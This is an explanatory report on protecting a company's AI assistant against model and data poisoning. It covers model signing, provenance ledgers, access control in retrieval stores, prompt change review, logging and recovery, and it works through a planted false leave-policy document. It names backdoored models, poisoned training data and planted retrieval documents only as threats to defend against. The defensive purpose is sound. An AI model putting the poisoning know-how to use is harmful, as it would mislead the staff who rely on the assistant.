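A company may never notice that someone has poisoned its model or planted a false document, so it has good reason to control what enters its assistant. Some controls apply to model files and others to data, including the documents the assistant retrieves. Others cover staff procedures, such as who may change the system prompt and how to undo a bad change. Many of these controls depend on records that the company must start keeping before anything goes wrong.

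### Hashing a file

The company can compare hashes to check whether the checkpoint it downloaded is the one the developer released. A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters.

The choice of hash function matters. If the function only added up the digits in a document, someone could change a leave policy from "25 days" to "52 days" and the result would still be 7. With a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, changing a single character produces a completely different number. Two files could in theory share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to construct such a pair.

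The developer publishes the hash of the checkpoint. The company computes the hash of its own copy, and if the two hashes differ, the files are different. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards bodies, requires developers to release hashes for any model components they make available to others.

An attacker who can replace a checkpoint on a website may also be able to replace the hash published beside it. A company that checks its download against that hash would then accept the wrong file.

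### Signing a list of hashes

A digital signature prevents this by tying the hash to a private key, which the developer creates and keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but producing one requires the private key.

RSA, a well-known signature method, works with very large numbers, but small ones show the principle. Say that the public key is the pair (3, 33), the private key is 7 and the hash of a file is 4. The developer raises the hash to the power of the private key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

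$$4^7 \bmod 33 = 16{,}384 \bmod 33 = 16$$

The signature is 16. The company raises it to the power of 3, from the public key, and gets the hash back:

$$16^3 \bmod 33 = 4{,}096 \bmod 33 = 4$$

If someone changed the file so that its hash became 5, the signature would still give 4 and the check would fail. Forging a signature for 5 requires the private key. Anyone could work out the private key, 7, from numbers this small, but real keys are hundreds of digits long. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend signature standards designed to resist such computers.

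A model usually consists of several files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signing all of them together, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The process has five steps:

1. A program hashes every file, including the weights, the settings and the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens.
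2. It writes a list, called a manifest, that gives each file's name and hash.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model files stay as they were.
5. The company checks the signature with the public key, hashes the files it downloaded and compares the results with the manifest.

Signing the whole set matters because a changed tokeniser or settings file could alter the model's behaviour even if the weights were genuine.

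The company still has to get the right public key from somewhere it trusts. OMS works with plain key pairs and with the certificate systems that many companies already run. It also works with Sigstore, a service that lets developers sign by logging in to an existing account instead of guarding a long-term key. With Sigstore, the company checks which account signed the model.

### What a valid signature proves

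A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since someone with the named party's key signed them, but not whether they were poisoned before that. Maruseac and colleagues write that a successful check confirms a model as "untampered and authentic", which is true only from the moment of signing. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists help against model and dataset poisoning as one of the benefits. Signing helps if the attacker swaps a file, but a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would sign the resulting checkpoint in good faith.

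The table assumes that the attacker can edit the download page and that the company knows the developer's real public key.

| What happened | Hash on the download page | Developer's signature |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker replaced the checkpoint but not the hash | Detects it | Detects it |
| The attacker replaced both | Misses it | Detects it |
| The attacker stole the private key and signed a new checkpoint | Misses it | Misses it |
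| The attacker put back an old, genuine version with a known flaw | Misses it | Misses it |
| Somebody poisoned the training data before release | Misses it | Misses it |

A stranger who publishes a backdoored model can also sign it, so a valid signature confirms only that the company has the stranger's model. The signature may still help investigators later find other models signed with the same key.

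To judge what happened before the signing, the company needs information about the training or a test of the model itself.

### File formats, fixed versions and inventories

A signature also doesn't make a file safe to open. Pickle files can run code as they load, and a malicious uploader can sign one. Safetensors, a widely used alternative, holds only blocks of numbers and a short header that gives each block's name, shape and position. The file contains no code for the loading program to run.

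Using safetensors files removes the danger that JFrog found in uploaded models, but they can contain backdoored weights as easily as any other format. Some models also come with their own code, which the company has to review separately or run on an isolated machine.

Pinning a model to a fixed version helps prevent a company from loading a genuine file that it hasn't approved. A name such as "latest" may refer to one checkpoint today and another tomorrow. If the company records the hash of the checkpoint it approved and loads only a file that matches, neither an attacker nor the developer can change the model without the company noticing. Pinning also leaves known flaws in place until someone approves an update, so the company needs a routine for reviewing new versions.

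ETSI requires companies to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, and recommends treating a major update as a new version that needs fresh security tests. Although such tests would probably miss a well-made backdoor, they could catch a clumsy one, like the backdoor that made Zhan and colleagues' largest model much worse at fixing software.

An inventory records where the company uses each component. ETSI requires the inventory to include the connections between assets. The leave assistant's inventory would list the checkpoint, the model it came from, any fine-tuning data, the embedding model, the vector store, the system prompt and the tools. Software developers call such a list a bill of materials, and Chu has published a machine-readable template called an ABOM, with a program that validates entries.

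If researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model, the company can use the inventory to look up which of its systems depend on that model. The inventory will have gaps where a supplier doesn't know or won't disclose a model's origin. ETSI allows companies to use poorly documented models, but they must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add other controls.

### Recording where training data came from

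Provenance records serve a similar purpose for data. ETSI expects that developers will usually discover poisoned public data after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document where the data came from, and recommends recording at least each page's address and the time of collection. If a website's owner later reports that intruders controlled the site from 3 to 9 March, the developer can check whether it collected pages from the site during that week.

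The records themselves need protection, because an insider who poisons a dataset might also edit its history. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a signed ledger to which people can add entries but not change old ones. One way to build it is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the new record, $H$ is the hash function and $h_i$ is the resulting hash. If somebody edits record 2, $h_2$ changes, which changes $h_3$ and every later hash. Anyone who kept a copy of the most recent hash will see the difference. An insider who controlled the whole ledger could recalculate all the hashes, so somebody else has to hold that copy.

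The agencies also recommend that the person who revises a dataset sign the revision. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes.

These controls don't check the content itself. If a worker adds a bad example and signs it, the record is still correct. The agencies acknowledge a similar limit in content credentials, which attach signed information about origin and edits to a media file but can't establish that the content is true.

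A company that buys a finished model can't inspect the ledger, so the agencies suggest asking the supplier to certify that the model is free from known compromised data. This certificate covers only compromises the supplier knows about, so a supplier that didn't know its data was poisoned could honestly provide one.

### Checking data before training

Hashes can protect datasets that consist only of web addresses. The agencies recommend that whoever compiles such a dataset record a hash of each item, and that anyone who later downloads the items discard those that no longer match. This check would exclude pictures changed by someone who bought an expired domain. It also excludes legitimate changes, so the dataset shrinks whenever a website owner crops an image or corrects a caption.

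Wikipedia's snapshots come out twice a month at known times, so an attacker can time an edit to get into one. The agencies propose capturing articles in random order or holding back recent edits until someone has reviewed them. They concede that the review relies on people recognising a malicious edit, which is harder when the edit looks valid to a person but affects what a model learns.

Pages from a general web crawl have no trusted earlier version to hash. The agencies suggest accepting information only if many websites agree on it. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the Pravda network already publishes the same stories on many sites. Counting websites is useful only if they are independent, and the rule would also exclude true information that only one site reports.

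In May 2025, the agencies recommended adding clean data until it outnumbers a small number of poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues cast doubt on this advice for backdoors, though it may still help against false claims.

The agencies also offer a rule for telling an attack from data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually diverges from its training data. They consider slow changes in performance more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This could help detect crude sabotage, but a backdoor needn't change average performance, and a patient attacker who added one false document a month would produce changes that look like drift.

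### Reading and writing in the retrieval store

The company can review its own documents much more thoroughly than a developer can review the web. It also knows who may read each of them, and the assistant should follow the same rules. When the indexing program copies a passage into the vector store, it can save the list of groups allowed to read the original. For a question from employee *u*, the search then considers only the documents in the set

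$$\{d : G(u) \cap R(d) \neq \varnothing\}$$

where *G(u)* is the set of groups the employee belongs to and *R(d)* is the set of groups that may read document *d*. A salesperson might belong to "all staff" and "sales". Only "personnel" may read the draft list of redundancies, so the sets have no group in common and the search never considers the draft. The system has to use the employee's identity for this. If it used the assistant's own account, which can read everything, the filter would have no effect.

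Information can get past these limits when the assistant writes new text. Suppose a personnel manager asks for a summary of the draft and the assistant saves the summary in its notes. NSA, CISA and FBI advise that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, so the summary should stay within the personnel department. Applied strictly, this advice could make an assistant's whole memory confidential after the assistant has read a few sensitive documents. Keeping a separate memory for each group would limit the problem.

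Microsoft says its Agent Governance Toolkit doesn't enforce classification labels on retrieved text, so a company that uses it has to add this protection itself. Microsoft suggests a separate layer that labels the text before it reaches the agent.

Read permissions don't protect against document D, the false leave policy, because its author wants everyone to read it. The relevant control is write permissions.

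| Document | Who may read it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| A: annual leave | All staff | Personnel |
| Draft list of redundancies | Personnel | Personnel |
| D: false leave policy | All staff | Anyone with access to the shared folder |

The company could index only folders that have a responsible owner, or let the assistant answer questions about leave only from documents that the personnel department controls. Either restriction would exclude some useful notes that colleagues write for one another. The company could keep those notes in the index with a label such as "unofficial", but the label would only influence how the model uses them, not guarantee it.

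*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a stricter design called CaMeL. CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program and runs it in an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from. The interpreter can then enforce rules about origin, so planted text can't silently take over the agent's commands. To stop the wrong number in document D, the company would need a specific rule, for example that the number of days in a leave request may come only from personnel records.

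### Changing a prompt

A system prompt is short enough for a person to read in full, so it is easier to review than almost anything else in the system. The company can handle changes to it much as software teams handle changes to code, with one person proposing a change and another approving it. The software then installs only the approved text and regularly runs the hash check that Kaptein and colleagues propose.

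Each control helps when another fails. At xAI, someone bypassed the review process in May 2025, so the system has to block unapproved prompts rather than rely on staff to follow a rule. An intruder who can write directly to the database where the prompt is stored, as CodeWall said its agent could at McKinsey, can change the prompt without review. Regularly comparing the stored prompt's hash with the approved hash would reveal the change, unless the intruder could also edit the approved hash.

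ETSI requires developers to keep an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts. It only recommends logging each change to the system prompt, even though such a log takes little effort to keep and would show who changed the prompt in an incident like xAI's.

The same separation of duties can protect fine-tuning data. If the person who writes examples can't approve them, a dishonest insider can't add malicious examples alone. ETSI also requires separate environments for development and model tuning, in which people have only the access they need. A developer can then experiment with a prompt without being able to change the one that staff use.

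Reviewers can fail too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may ignore approval requests or click through them, which creates an "illusion of oversight". The warning is about people who approve an agent's actions, but a manager who approves twenty prompt changes every Friday may do the same.

Passwords and access keys should stay out of prompts. If a prompt has ever contained a key, the company has to cancel the key and issue a new one, even if the key has since been deleted from the prompt, because someone may have copied it. Microsoft recommends credentials that expire quickly, because its toolkit doesn't revoke those that an agent received for an earlier task.

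### Logs and recovery

When the company discovers document D, it needs to know who received a wrong answer, so the log for each answer should record the employee, the versions of the model and prompt, and the hash of every retrieved passage. The company can find the affected conversations by searching for D's hash. ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions, but only recommends that they analyse the logs for signs of poisoning or other unexpected behaviour.

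Microsoft's toolkit logs what an agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. The company would have to check the leave system to see which 30-day requests went through. It would also have to restrict access to the log, because the log would contain employees' questions about illness or parental leave.

How much the company can undo depends on what the attacker altered.

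| Altered asset | How to restore it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Reinstall the last approved version | Decisions based on earlier answers |
| Retrieved document | Remove it from both the folder and the index | Leave requests, saved summaries, agent memories |
| Swapped checkpoint | Load the version with the approved hash | Models that someone fine-tuned from the wrong one |
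| Company's fine-tuning data | Remove the bad examples and repeat the fine-tuning from a clean model | Other models trained on the assistant's output |
| Pretraining data | Retrain from a checkpoint saved before the poison, or from the start | Every model already built on the poisoned one |

ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore "a known good state", but it is often hard to know which state was good. If D entered the store on 3 March and the company discovered it on 20 March, every backup made between those dates contains D. Restoring the backup from 2 March would remove D, along with more than two weeks of legitimate changes. A log of writes to the store lets the company remove D alone.

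If a model has a backdoor, the company using it may not know when the poisoning happened and may have no earlier checkpoint to return to. Only the developer can retrain a pretrained model from scratch, and further training on clean data has had mixed results in removing backdoors in experiments. A company that downloaded the model may have to switch to another and repeat its fine-tuning.

The agent might also have saved a note in its memory that staff get 30 days. Searching for D's hash would find that note only if the agent recorded which document it came from.

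ETSI requires developers and operators to write and test recovery plans. In a simple test for the leave assistant, one person could add a harmless false document to a copy of the system, and a colleague could try to find and remove everything that came from it.

### Document D and each control

Which controls work depends on the details of the attack. In the example so far, a colleague adds D to a shared folder. The company could get the same wrong answer if an intruder edited document A inside the vector store, or if the personnel department published the wrong number by mistake.

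| Control | Colleague adds D | Intruder edits A in the store | Personnel publishes the wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the model | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Scan for hidden instructions | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Read rights | Miss it | Miss it | Miss it |
| Write rights on leave policies | Stop it | Miss it if the intruder bypasses them | Miss it |
| Review by personnel before indexing | Probably catches it | Misses it, because the edit comes later | Misses it unless a second person notices |
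| Comparison with approved hashes | Stops it if only approved documents have a hash on the list | Catches it | Misses it |
| Comparison with the leave system's records | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it if those records are right |

How the company adds hashes to its list determines whether they keep D out. If the indexing program automatically records a hash for everything it finds, D gets one on arrival and passes every later check. If someone in personnel has to approve a document before its hash goes on the list, D never enters the index. The cryptography is the same in both cases, so all the protection against D comes from the approval.

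Requiring colleagues to sign what they upload would not stop D either, because the signature would be valid. The company would know whom to ask about the upload, which might deter a colleague acting alone but not someone using a stolen account.

A large company cannot review every document this carefully, but its personnel department can check the few that state how much leave employees get. The company could start with documents that lead to payments, legal commitments or automatic actions, and accept less certainty about low-stakes documents such as lunch menus.

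Voting among retrieved passages and checking the agent's actions cover only part of the remaining risk. A model scanner would find nothing because the model is clean.

### Controls with the same blind spot

Companies often combine several controls in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If three controls each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, all three together miss

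$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.1\%$$

This calculation fails when the controls have a common weakness. Suppose that a share *b* of attacks gets past every control, and that each of *k* controls independently misses a share *m* of the rest. The total share missed is

$$b + (1 - b)m^k$$

Let *b* be 5%. Then *m* must be about 5.3% for each control to still miss 10% overall. The next table compares the two cases.

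| Number of controls | Independent failures | 5% of attacks in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |

Someone who tested each control separately would see the same 10% failure rate in both cases. But out of 1,000 attacks, one would get through all three independent controls, and about 50 would get through the three that share a weakness. A fourth control with the same weakness would stop almost none of those 50.

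Three filters that look for hidden instructions are a good example, even if they come from different suppliers. All three miss D because it contains no instructions. Even the 5% is optimistic if the attacker knows about the filters, since that attacker can send only documents like D.

Controls complement one another better when they use different information. For example, write permissions restrict who can submit a document, while a comparison with the leave system checks the number in it. Both can still fail if the personnel department enters 30 days in the leave system by mistake and then uses that figure to write the policy, because the department is allowed to submit the document and the two figures match.

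Chu's survey of 116 papers suggests that published research leaves some common gaps in defence. It sorts the papers into 28 combinations of agent layer and attack timing. Seven combinations have no published defence, and attacks have been documented for three of those seven. Chu sorted the papers alone and didn't count unpublished defences used in industry, so the exact numbers are uncertain. A company that buys more tools for the well-studied combinations would still leave the others unprotected.

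Some controls don't have to recognise an attack. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rule that no agent should have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally at the same time. Removing any one of the three makes data theft much harder, however cleverly the attacker words an instruction. The rule wouldn't help with D, because a wrong answer about leave can do harm even if no data goes outside the company.

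### Official guidance and EU law

Much of the newer US guidance is unfinished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the agency's general catalogue of security controls to AI. The project took this name in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST plans guidance for assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents and developers.

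When NIST updated the project's page that month, the newest document on it was *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a January outline for predictive systems that doesn't cover the leave assistant. The outline assumes that an organisation already has its ordinary security controls in place. This is sensible because signing a model offers little protection if anyone can log in to the server it is on.

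NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, which applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI, is still a draft, and NIST is reviewing public comments on it. According to the National Law Review, the draft extends supplier checks to the provenance and integrity of data. NIST has already produced a separate profile for developers, SP 800-218A, which identifies the model files and related items that matter most for security and describes ways to protect them.

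ETSI's standard is further along, having been adopted in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as their own. It separates requirements from recommendations, so a customer can write it into a contract and check whether a supplier complies. ETSI warns that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even with controls.

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties to address poisoning only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system performs, what it produces or how people use it. Where appropriate, providers must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pretrained components used in training (model poisoning).

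These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 regulation from the European Union set two new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Most systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

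The leave assistant would probably not be high-risk if it only answered questions. Even if it were, Article 15 would not clearly cover document D. Its definition of data poisoning refers to training data, but D is in a retrieval store. Its general duty of resilience is broader, but a colleague with permission to use the shared folder may not count as an "unauthorised third party".

The words "where appropriate" also leave providers much to interpret. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, examines the difficulty of applying these provisions in light of machine learning research and is intended to help standards bodies make them more precise. If a high-risk system meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the law treats it as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the product's EU declaration of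 conformity covers them.

### How many organisations use these controls

The guidance and specifications discussed here lack good figures on what share of organisations or model hubs use the controls. Maruseac and colleagues say that OMS is ready for adoption, but they don't report how many models are signed or how many users check the signatures. In April 2025, Google described a plan to build signing into the upload process of model hubs and a later goal of extending it to datasets (Google, 2025).

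Other evidence is indirect. Yang and colleagues rarely found access secrets in leaked prompts, but they studied public applications, which may not represent assistants inside companies. A survey that only asks whether companies have a security tool could overstate how many are protected, because a tool such as Microsoft's toolkit may contain safeguards that nobody has connected.

A figure for signed models would have a similar problem. Signing protects a download only if the developer signs the model, the user checks the signature and the software refuses to load a model that fails. If developers signed 40% of downloaded models, users checked a quarter of those and every failed check blocked loading, the protected share would be

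$$0.40 \times 0.25 \times 1 = 10\%$$

These numbers are invented, but a survey could measure all three. It would also have to state who paid for it and how the respondents were chosen, because a company that sells signing tools may mostly reach customers who already care about signatures.
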